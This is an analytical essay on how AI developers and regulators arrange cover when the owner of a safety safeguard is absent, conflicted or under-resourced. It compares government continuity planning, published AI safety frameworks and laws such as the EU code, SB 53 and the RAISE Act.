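# Contingency planning for safety responsibilities when the named owner cannot perform them

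## Named owners of safeguards and the ways they become unavailable

Organisations that run dangerous technology usually give each safeguard a named owner, the person or unit on record as responsible for it. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm. At an AI company, it might be a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, the security around the model's files, or the review before a release. AI developers now name owners in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer.

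Naming an owner for a safeguard makes clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it also makes the safeguard depend on one person's health, career and independence, or on one unit's budget. Contingency planning for safety responsibilities means deciding in advance what happens to the safeguard when its owner cannot do the job. The resulting plan, called a cover arrangement, specifies who stands in, what triggers the change, what authority the stand-in has and how long the arrangement lasts. Governments and older regulated industries have long written such plans, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

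### Doing, deciding and answering

Owning a safeguard involves several responsibilities that different people can hold. For a misuse filter, these are adjusting the filter and reading its logs, deciding whether it is good enough or the product must wait, and answering for the result to the chief executive, the board, a regulator or a court. One person may do all of this in a small company, but in a larger one the owner typically makes the decision and answers for the result while a team does the engineering work.

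Aviation rules distinguish accountability from responsibility. An airline with a formal safety management system has an "accountable executive", who, according to the international manual quoted by the insurance broker Gallagher (2026), has ultimate authority over safe operation and controls both money and staff. Gallagher makes the usual distinction that accountability means obligations that nobody can delegate, while responsibilities are functions and activities that can be delegated. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2008) make the same distinction. An accountable executive may assign the management of the safety system to another person if the company's manual describes the assignment and its scope. That person must report systemic deficiencies to the executive, who remains responsible. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 5.23* requires a company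 to define the safety accountability of executives, managers and employees, and to identify separately which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

An owner can therefore delegate tasks fairly freely and authority within written limits, but usually cannot delegate accountability. But this rule assumes the accountable person is available to supervise. The Canadian assignee reports to an executive, and if that executive is unconscious in hospital, nobody receives the reports. Holding someone accountable for decisions she could neither see nor stop achieves little. Such an absence calls for succession, in which another person takes over the post and becomes accountable for what happens in it.

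### Gate decisions and running duties

In an invented example, an AI developer plans to release a new model on Thursday. The head of its biological-misuse safeguards, which keep users from getting help with biological weapons, must first sign a statement that the safeguards are adequate. On Tuesday morning she goes into hospital and cannot take calls. Overnight, the company's monitoring of its current model has flagged several accounts that seem to be splitting a series of refused questions about a pathogen among themselves, and nobody has yet decided whether to block them. Her deputy joined three weeks ago. The next most senior person who knows the system is the head of product, who wants the release to go ahead.

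The signature is a gate decision, a one-off approval without which work may not proceed. The alert belongs to a running duty, a safety task that somebody must perform continuously. One person often holds both, but their absence affects each differently. Waiting for a signature is cautious because the model stays unreleased, provided that the company keeps to its own rule. The danger is that the delay creates pressure to find anyone who will sign. Waiting to handle the alert is reckless because the current model keeps answering questions and the accounts stay open.

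A stop rule changes that default by forbidding an activity to continue while no qualified responsible person is available. The rule adds little to a gate decision beyond firmness, but for a running duty it may mean switching off a service that customers are using, which is much harder to do on a colleague's word.

### How owners become unavailable

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018, updated 2024) advises planning for impacts rather than causes. A spare machine can replace a lost one whatever destroyed the original. This works for people up to a point, since the same plan can cover an owner who has influenza and one who is on jury service. But different kinds of absence remove different things along with the owner, and a list of deputies replaces only some of them.

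A short absence is the mildest case, because the owner will return and may be reachable in the meantime. Her stand-in needs enough authority to keep things going and some guidance on which decisions to leave for her return. When an owner leaves suddenly, the organization also loses whatever she never wrote down, such as why the filter's threshold is set where it is, which outside expert to call, and where the test results are. A proper handover, the transfer of duties, information and authority from one holder to the next, is impossible with someone who has died or walked out after a quarrel, so the records must already exist.

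If the company does not replace her, her departure leaves a vacancy, a period in which the post exists but nobody permanently holds it. People get used to a vacancy when the stand-in copes, so recruitment slips, and someone the company picked for two weeks can still be signing releases a year later. Time limits are the common remedy. The Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits how long acting officials may fill US government posts that need Senate confirmation, and British financial regulation has a 12-week rule for temporary cover of senior posts.

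Conflicts of interest are awkward to plan for because the owner is still present and able to work. For example, a large part of her pay may depend on an upcoming release. No absence triggers the plan, so someone else must have the power to declare the conflict. The owner should not choose her own replacement, and a subordinate whose promotion she controls is a doubtful choice.

An owner may also remain in her post but lack the staff or money to do the job. For example, she may keep sending her quarterly report while alerts pile up because half of the analysts have left. A stand-in would face the same shortage. Reserve funds, borrowed staff, or reducing the activity that needs monitoring would help. FEMA notes that an organisation can transfer some functions to another body to relieve overloaded staff.

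When management abolishes the unit responsible for a safeguard, the owner and the deputy lose their roles on the same day. Management would normally activate the cover arrangement, but it also ordered the closure, so the plan has to bind it in advance, for instance by forbidding closure until another named person has accepted each duty. If the whole company fails, no colleague is left to take over. A safeguard that must outlast the company, such as protection for model files that a thief could still use, then depends on an outside party with money, access and a legal right to act.

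In a common-cause failure, one event disables both the owner and the stand-in. Basing the stand-in at a different site protects against some of these failures. A deputy in another city can carry on after a flood at headquarters, but she loses her job with everyone else if a reorganisation closes the team.

### Succession, delegation and devolution

The most developed tools for replacing an absent owner come from government continuity planning, which aims to keep essential public functions going through disasters. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) requires each US federal agency to designate a "Mission Owner" for every essential function. The Mission Owner is the senior position accountable for the function, with authority over its planning and budget. The directive then relies on three instruments.

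An order of succession is a ranked list of who takes over a post. FEMA requires at least three entries, listed by position rather than by name, which saves an agency from rewriting the list whenever someone resigns. The order must also include the criteria for activating it and a procedure for notifying people when it takes effect. Where possible, key posts need a successor who works at a different location.

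A delegation of authority sets out what the successor may do. It must state in writing the powers and any exceptions to them, whether the holder may delegate further, what starts and ends the arrangement, and how long it lasts. FEMA accepts that some powers require particular training or certification, and that an agency may have to delegate those to specific individuals rather than to job titles. Judging whether an AI model gives real help towards a pathogen looks like such a power. In the invented case, the order of succession would make the three-week deputy the successor, but a careful delegation might let her block accounts without letting her sign off on a release.

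Devolution transfers both a function and the legal authority for it to other staff, normally at another site. A city might devolve to its county or to a neighbouring city. FEMA recommends devolution for functions that cannot pause, since the receiving staff are already in place and can take over with almost no interruption. It takes a good deal of preparation. *Continuity Programs* (2026), a Department of Energy order approved that August, requires headquarters offices to sign a written agreement with the receiving unit, share their analyses of how each function works, hand over information about contracts and records, and help train the unit's staff. Their continuity plans must also provide for full capability at alternate locations within 12 hours of activation, and for operations that last at least 30 days. Twelve hours would be ample for Thursday's signature but could be far too long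 for the open alert.

All of this depends on somebody noticing that the owner has gone. FEMA separates active triggers, where a leader decides to activate the plan, from passive triggers, where no leader is available and the plan takes effect under criteria set in advance. An AI developer could easily adopt a passive trigger in which the stand-in gains the owner's powers over an urgent alert if the owner has not acknowledged it within 30 minutes. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a stricter line on active triggers by recommending that only one person have the authority to activate a plan, with a clearly identified successor. This prevents contradictory orders but adds another named owner who may be away. NIST also advises against relying on email for the notification, because the sender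 cannot know that anyone has read it. It recommends that staff know their roles well enough to act without the plan in front of them.

These instruments were written for hurricanes, cyberattacks and power cuts, on the assumption that leaders want the function to continue. They work well when the holder of a safety post falls ill or leaves suddenly, but offer much less when the holder has a conflict of interest or an executive would rather not have the safeguard. The American rules may also change. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called for a review of national continuity policies within 180 days, although the Department of Energy's 2026 order still builds on the 2024 directive.

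### What a cover arrangement has to settle

For the developer with the sick owner, the open alert and the Thursday release, a usable cover arrangement would answer at least these questions:

1. Who declares the owner unavailable, and what happens if nobody does?
2. Who takes over, and who is next if that person is also away or left the company last month?
3. Does the stand-in have a stake in the release? The head of product plainly does.
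4. Which powers pass? Blocking accounts, delaying the release and approving the release are separate powers, and the stand-in need not receive all of them.
5. Can the stand-in use those powers today, with working access to the logs and test results and enough expertise to read them?
6. Where are the owner's notes on the safeguards, including any doubts that she had not yet raised with anyone?
7. If no qualified person is available, does the release wait? Does the current model stay online?
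8. How long may the cover last, and who must act when the time runs out?
9. Whom must the company tell, inside and outside?
10. Who answers later for what the stand-in decided, and may the owner reverse it when she returns?

Different people can cover the two duties. An experienced incident responder could take the alert within minutes, while the release waits for someone with the authority to refuse it.

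### Voluntary frameworks, codes and law

How far a company must answer such questions depends on whether they arise from a voluntary framework, a code that helps to show compliance, or binding law. A company writes its own voluntary framework and can usually rewrite it, so it is restrained mainly by its reputation and any promises it has made to customers or investors. A compliance code, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, describes one accepted way to meet a legal duty, and a company that prefers another way has to show that it works. Companies must follow binding law, and an authority can enforce it.

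The same requirement can be binding for some organizations and not for others. FEMA's directive requires federal agencies to have orders of succession, but its circular only recommends them to private companies. The Department of Energy's order binds its own offices, but binds contractors only if their contracts include the requirements.

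## Naming one officer and leaving cover to the company

The simplest arrangement is for a developer to name one officer as accountable for safety and handle absences much as it would for a head of sales. The public knows which post is responsible, and the company decides who covers when the officer is sick and what powers that person has. Anthropic's safety framework is close to a pure example of this design. Microsoft and xAI have published looser versions.

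### Why a company might arrange its own cover

When a company names one officer, staff know whose refusal counts. According to NIST guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-2.3* (2026), some organisations give a designated officer authority, staff and a budget to look after their AI systems. An officer with all three is also well placed to prepare her own cover, because she can train a deputy and pay for the deputy's time.

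Internal cover is also fast. A chief executive can choose a stand-in with one phone call, knowing who built the filter, who is awake and who is about to resign. Getting outside approval could take days. A list published in the spring also cannot show who is available on a given night in autumn.

Roles at AI companies change quickly too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, xAI went from three risk areas needing an owner to four risk domains. A detailed public cover plan would have needed rewriting each time. If nobody rewrote it, an urgent alert could go to someone who had left months before.

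Finally, the pool of possible stand-ins is small, because few people can judge whether a model gives real help towards making a pathogen, and some of the evidence is too sensitive for most staff to see. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its full risk assessments with all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. A stand-in outside that group could not read everything she was approving. Strict eligibility rules might leave nobody eligible, but without them a sensible manager could pick the best person available and limit what they decide.

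### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic commits to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. The officer has six listed duties:

- proposing updates to the policy as needed
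- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing implementation, including whether the work gets sufficient resources
- receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies

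The officer also shares the main approval decision with the chief executive. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, the protections in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it may go ahead. Afterwards they inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects most of the Board.

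Version 3.4 does not mention a deputy, delegate or acting officer in any of its 21 pages, including the appendices and change log. The promise to maintain the position gives some protection against its abolition. It arguably also rules out a long vacancy, since a company with no designated officer would hardly be maintaining the position. But the policy sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and has no rule on who acts in the meantime.

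This matters more for some steps than others, because the policy assigns some to the officer alone, some to the officer and the chief executive jointly, and some to several people who can each act independently.

| Step in version 3.4 | Who acts | If the officer is away |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a Risk Report and the plans that follow | Chief executive and officer together | Stalls, unless someone departs from the text |
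| Propose a change to the policy | Chief executive and officer; the Board then approves, in consultation with the Trust | Stalls |
| Judge that a public Risk Report is significantly redacted | Any one of officer, chief executive, Board or Trust | Continues |
| Request an external review of a Risk Report | Trust | Continues |
| Receive a report of noncompliance | Officer or another recipient | Continues |
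| Review major contracts | Officer | No substitute named |
| Interpret the policy | Officer | No substitute named |

The redaction test is the best protected of these steps. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted, meaning it omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. Any one of four parties can find that a report is significantly redacted, so an officer who is absent or would rather avoid the review cannot hold up the finding.

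The other half of the test is more fragile. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The policy does not list several people who can each reach that conclusion, and it leaves judgment calls on interpretation to the officer. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged in a safety document that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But someone will have to decide when a particular model triggers the external review, and that looks like the officer's job.

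A step that needs two people cannot go ahead when one of them is missing, which is sometimes useful. For example, while the officer is in hospital, the chief executive cannot propose a looser policy alone. But this protection lasts only while the officer holds the post, and the policy does not specify who appoints the officer or prevent a quick replacement.

The three-to-six-month interval between Risk Reports allows for some delay in approval. But a report must describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, so if a long absence stretched approval to six weeks, the drafters would have to update the report. Model releases allow less delay, because the officer still approves relevant deployment decisions even though Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. Even a week's illness could coincide with a launch.

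Anthropic requires extra approvals when it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. The Board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, "rather than just the CEO and RSO". This most naturally means that their approvals are added to the officer's. The CEO, the Board and the Trust would then all examine the decision too, which makes a careless approval less likely, but none of them formally replaces the officer.

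### Complaints that reach, or concern, the officer

Anthropic has been more explicit about cover in its procedure for reporting breaches of the policy. The December 2025 edition of its noncompliance reporting policy lets a delegate act for the officer, but sends complaints about the officer to the company's President. Treating absence and conflict of interest separately is sensible, because a delegate the officer chose would be a poor judge of the officer's conduct.

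The procedure covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic handles violations of law and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. Authority to handle complaints under this procedure does not give a delegate the power to approve a model.

Version 3.4 is stricter on conflicts of interest. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. When a complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member. A President works alongside the officer and may want the same release to succeed, whereas a director's role includes supervising them both. The improvement could be small, though, because Anthropic does not require the director to be independent of management,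 so an executive with a Board seat would qualify.

The December edition is also no longer the latest. According to its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) released a new edition to staff in February 2026 and posted it on March 24. The company says the new edition adds reporting channels, lets employees ask informally about possible breaches, and aligns with version 3.0 of the main policy. Under version 3.4 of the main policy, which came later, if complaints about the officer still go to the President, they must also go to a Board member.

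Anthropic needed only a few lines to say who handles a complaint when the officer is away or is the subject of the complaint. It could use about the same space to say who approves a model's release when the officer can't, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why it hasn't.

### Risk owners at xAI

In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI planned to assign a separate "risk owner" to each of three risks instead of naming one senior officer (xAI, 2025). The risks were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means people losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system. This design is appealing because if one owner fell ill, the other two would at least understand the role.

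Later versions of the framework have less detail about who owns what. The August 2025 version (xAI, 2025) kept the risk owners but dropped the list of areas. The December version (xAI, 2025) also made them responsible for watching for critical incidents and periodically auditing to enforce the framework. The June 30, 2026 version (xAI, 2026) keeps the monitoring but not the audits. It mentions risk owners in one sentence, in the section on incident reporting, and gives no names, posts or stand-ins. Its short governance section refers in general terms to internal structures and to legal and compliance reviews.

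Removing audits from the owner's duties could help or hurt. An owner who protects against a risk, watches for incidents and audits the result is checking her own work, and when she is absent, the safeguard loses both its manager and its auditor. Giving the audits to someone else would fix that, but xAI does not name anyone who took them over.

xAI has also softened its language on emergencies. In its February 2025 draft, it wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if letting it run materially and unjustifiably raised the chance of a catastrophe. Since August 2025, it has written that it "may" do so. It has always assigned the decision to an unspecified "we", which at least allows someone other than the risk owner to act but makes no particular person responsible for doing so.

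Outside scores from July 2025 show how differently the two designs can perform. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gave xAI 75% for having clearly defined owners for every key risk, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI and Meta 10% each, and Google DeepMind 0%. On whether a company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, Anthropic scored 75% and the other four scored 0%. xAI also scored only 10% for its rules on go/no-go decisions, where Anthropic scored 75%. This fits the texts, since xAI's owners reduce and monitor risks, but xAI does not give them authority to approve or refuse a release. xAI dropped its three named areas a month after the scores, so its high mark for defined owners may not describe the current framework. Neither the criterion on risk owners nor the one on executive risk officers covers who stands in for them.

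### Delegates at Microsoft and alternative proposers at OpenAI

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the final decision on deploying a model to the Executive Officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme "(or their delegates)", and that phrase is its only provision for their absence. The officers or their delegates receive the test results and a recommendation, which must show that protections have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that it can be deployed securely. They must also judge whether the staff behind the recommendation tried in good faith to find out what the model can do.

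The delegates keep a release from stalling when an executive is unavailable. But Microsoft does not publicly identify them, set qualifications for them, limit how long they may serve or exclude people with an interest in the release. FEMA requires much more of a written delegation, though Microsoft may well have the rest in internal documents. Microsoft does publish an independence rule for a related decision, requiring the experts who decide whether to bring in qualified outsiders to be independent of the team that developed the model. A similar rule for delegates would exclude members of that team, who are the most obvious bad choice.

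OpenAI relies less on any single officer. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, has a central part in release decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the group may propose changes to the rules, as may the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel or executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes then go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company for oversight.

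This arrangement avoids the deadlock that Anthropic's joint rule would produce, so a developer can close a dangerous gap in its rules even when one person is ill. It also lets executives propose a weaker rule while the heads of safety are away, which Anthropic's chief executive could not do alone. The better design depends on whether a developer more often needs to tighten its rules quickly or to resist loosening them.

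### The hospital case under internal cover

Suppose the developer in the invented case had copied Anthropic's design and named only one officer, its head of biological-misuse safeguards. She is in hospital, the release is due on Thursday, and the suspicious accounts are still open.

The accounts are the easier problem, because an incident responder can block them and tell the chief executive afterwards. No published document needs to name the responder. The company needs a rota, working passwords and a shared understanding that staff may block accounts before asking. OpenAI says its security incident response runs around the clock, and one person's illness disrupts a team on shifts far less than a role held by one named person. At a company where only the risk owner feels entitled to act, the accounts would stay open until somebody reached her.

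The release needs approval from both the chief executive and the officer, so on a literal reading of the policy it has to wait. On Wednesday afternoon the chief executive might consider two alternatives. The first is to sign alone, reasoning that the policy cannot have been meant to let one illness stop the company. But the authority to interpret the policy belongs to the officer, who is in hospital. The second is to designate a new officer, either the inexperienced deputy or the head of product.

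Anthropic's policy would not clearly exclude the head of product from standing in for the named officer. The company is much stricter about outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family ties, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. The same conditions apply to everyone above them in their own organisation's reporting line. Employees often hold shares in their company, so a developer could hardly apply all these conditions to an internal stand-in, but it could still bar the person in charge of the release.

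Under Microsoft's wording, the release could go ahead on time. If the responsible executive had made the head of product a delegate, the head of product's signature would be valid under the published framework, though a careful executive would have chosen someone else months earlier.

So the outcome depends almost entirely on the chief executive, and can differ between companies with the same published policy. A good chief executive quickly has the accounts blocked, tells customers that the model will be a week late, and asks a qualified colleague to review the test results with the deputy. One under pressure from investors appoints the head of product.

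### Cover that outsiders cannot check

The main objection to leaving cover to the company is that customers and regulators cannot tell a developer with a trained deputy, a written delegation and a tested call list from one with none of these. They would find out only after an absence had gone badly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, makes a broader form of this complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his review of version 3.0. He argues that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time, and he calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. But he thinks a few parts do matter, including the points at which senior figures, the Board and the Trust can veto a big advance in capabilities. If he is right about that, it matters a good deal who holds the officer's veto while the officer is away.

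Anthropic could fairly reply that changes to the policy need the Board's approval and that it publishes each new version with a record of what changed. A plan for cover could also exist without being public, either in the separate compliance documents that deal with legal requirements or in ordinary staff procedures. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that one of those compliance documents, the "frontier compliance framework", is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally.

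Others inside and outside the company could also notice a missing officer. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. The Board and the Trust receive each approval decision, and the Board gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. About once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

These checks would probably catch a missing approval, but they are much less likely to catch an unsuitable stand-in. The outside reviewer compares what the company did with what it promised to do. Issuing a Risk Report without the officer's approval would be a breach, but if the company had made the deputy acting officer after three weeks in the job, neither the reviewer nor an employee who complained would have a published commitment to cite.

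A company might also keep its cover private so that lobbyists and attackers do not know whom to approach. That is a good reason to withhold names, but a weak one to withhold the rules. The company could publish the rules without the names by listing successors by position, as FEMA requires of agencies. In three or four sentences, it could state which post comes next, exclude whoever is responsible for the release, and set a time limit. The chief executive could still appoint a suitable person within minutes. The company would mainly give up the freedom to make an exception on the day of a launch.

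## What AI laws and codes require about who is responsible

A law or code could require a company to name an owner for each safeguard, give the owner resources and have someone ready to take over. The main rules on advanced AI include some of these requirements, but none requires a stand-in for a person who makes safety decisions.

Three of the rules apply to developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duties of the state law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Federal agencies that use AI follow a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget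 office. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer.

| Rule | Must someone be named? | Must they have resources? | Must anyone be ready to replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission code | Yes, board committees and executives, or an equivalent structure | Yes, of four kinds | No |
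| California | No, the company describes its governance practices | No | No |
| New York State Senate, 2026 text | Only contacts for officials' questions | No | Only a second and third contact |
| Vought, for federal agencies | Yes, a Chief AI Officer | Yes, in general terms | No, but the agency must report a vacancy |

### The EU code's four responsibilities

The code's eighth commitment concerns "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It divides the management of that risk into four responsibilities. A signatory, meaning a company that has signed the code, must allocate them as suits its structure among its board, its executives, its operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The European Commission does not insist on one organisation chart, but it presumes that a company has complied if it follows this pattern:

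- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A board committee does this, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, and they assign parts of it to operational managers.
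- Support and monitoring means helping with the risk process and checking on it, including by conducting risk assessments. At least one executive does this, for example a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate. A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee does this with help from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outsiders.

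Smaller companies may give oversight mainly to a single board member, and their boards can provide the assurance themselves through periodic assessments.

The code gives the head of product, a doubtful stand-in in the hospital case, as an example of a suitable risk owner. The idea is that whoever creates a risk should have to manage it, while a separate executive oversees that work. If the chief risk officer goes on leave and the head of product fills in, that separation is lost, because one person is both launching the model and checking whether the launch is safe. The code makes no exception for temporary holders, so the company would probably lose the presumption of compliance during that time, though it could still argue that it had met the underlying duty in some other way. The separation rule therefore limits who can stand in, but it does not require the company to have a stand-in.

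The code is more specific about resources than the other rules. Management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, in amounts appropriate to the risk. This helps an owner who stays in post while her analysts leave. It would also help a deputy, who can do little except trust the people who want to launch if she cannot see the old test results or pay for the computing time to repeat the tests. But the duty covers people to whom the company has assigned responsibilities, so a deputy who is filling in informally has no clear claim to these resources.

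The same commitment asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include giving staff who assess risk enough independence, and not dismissing or demoting people who report systemic risks to the authorities. These measures address the loss of an owner through retaliation, but they are only examples, and they don't cover an owner whose post management abolishes to save money.

None of these measures mentions absence. The chapter plans only for a lack of independent external evaluators, whom a developer normally needs to test its model. If the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Although the code does not require it, a company could treat an absent risk officer similarly, by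 searching early and demanding a wider margin of safety for any release during the vacancy.

Some of the code's other duties put pressure on a company to arrange cover for absent staff. After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The company gets more time only in exceptional circumstances, and one employee's illness would be a weak excuse at a large company. Someone must therefore be available to write and send the report, although the code doesn't specify who.

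A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, so the regulator can see more than the public. It must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence to the framework has weakened or will weaken materially. A long vacancy in the monitoring post could arguably be such a ground, although the code's examples are about incidents, changes in development and safeguards that have become less effective.

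### California's duty to describe governance

SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The framework provision contains nothing else about who is responsible, and California does not require the companies to designate a person, give anyone a budget or arrange a replacement.

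OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 as both its California framework and the public summary of its EU framework. The short section on responsibility assigns duties to companies and a board. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The section mentions legal and compliance reviews in general terms and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's other safety policy, for more about release decisions.

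Assigning responsibility to a company has the advantage that its legal duty does not change when the head of safety falls ill or resigns. But an engineer who finds suspicious accounts at three in the morning needs a person or team to contact. OpenAI has a separate incident plan for that situation, with procedures for judging severity and notifying the appropriate teams, and response teams that can contain the problem. The ongoing duty is therefore better covered than the section on responsibility suggests.

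Of the four responsibilities in the EU code, OpenAI's section clearly allocates only oversight. It does not specify which executive owns the risks, which one monitors them independently or who provides assurance, so readers cannot tell whether anyone would cover for them. The unredacted version for the AI Office may well identify these posts. California's statute sets no minimum level of detail, so a general description seems to be enough there.

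SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore its own rules. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had published a framework under which the head of biological-misuse safeguards must approve each release. Launching on Thursday without her approval would breach the duty to follow the framework. The company must also publish a summary of the steps it took under the framework no later than the launch, and it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The chief executive would have to delay the launch, publish a summary that lacks her approval, or risk making a false statement. If the framework only promised "appropriate internal review", the launch could go ahead with just the head of product's approval.

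### New York's senior personnel and three contacts

New York's law originally went further. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, required a developer's written safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *New York's RAISE Act*. The analysis mentions no duty to give those people resources or to have replacements ready. Even so, a company would have had to name someone, and a regulator could have asked where that person was.

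Hochul had already agreed with lawmakers to amend the law, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports. The New York State Senate text repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that omits the duty to designate senior personnel. Large developers must instead describe their internal governance practices, under a requirement worded almost the same as California's. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it. A regulator might use that difference to press for more than OpenAI's few paragraphs.

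The new version also requires large developers to name three contacts, similar to FEMA's three-deep orders of succession. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that gives the names and contact details of a point of contact, a secondary contact and a tertiary contact. It must file again whenever the information changes materially, and a contact's resignation would probably count. The state can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information.

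The statute makes the point of contact responsible only for receiving inquiries about the law from government bodies. It gives the contact no power over a release, no access to test results and no budget. It also sets no qualifications, so a company could list a lawyer who has never seen the misuse filter. If a state official called during the hospital case, the second contact might answer promptly and pass on the question while the accounts stayed open and the release still lacked a qualified reviewer. The company would have to tell New York if the listed contact left, but not if the head of biological-misuse safeguards left, unless her departure changed something else in the filing.

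New York's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than California's 15 days. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after deciding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The deadline depends on what the company knows, so an owner's absence does not pause it. A compliance guide, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment in their frameworks, name backup personnel for incident reporting and rehearse with a simulated incident. This is sensible advice, but the law does not require backup personnel.

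The deadlines would probably not help with the suspicious accounts. New York defines a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, certain thefts or losses of control that cause death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Several users splitting up questions about a pathogen would not meet that definition until something much worse had happened, and the stand-in is most useful before then.

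### Chief AI Officers in US agencies

The clearest duty to name a person applies to agencies that use AI, not to companies that build it. In an April 2025 memorandum, Vought gave the head of every federal agency 60 days to retain or designate a Chief AI Officer. The agency may choose an existing official with significant AI expertise, such as its chief information officer. At the largest agencies, the officer must hold a senior executive post or an equivalent. The agency must give the officer the authority needed for the job and allocate appropriate resources to the memorandum's requirements.

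This is the only one of the four rules that mentions a vacancy. An agency must notify OMB within 30 days when its officer changes or the position is vacant. But the provision creating the post does not require an acting officer, set a deadline for finding a successor or specify who performs the duties in the meantime.

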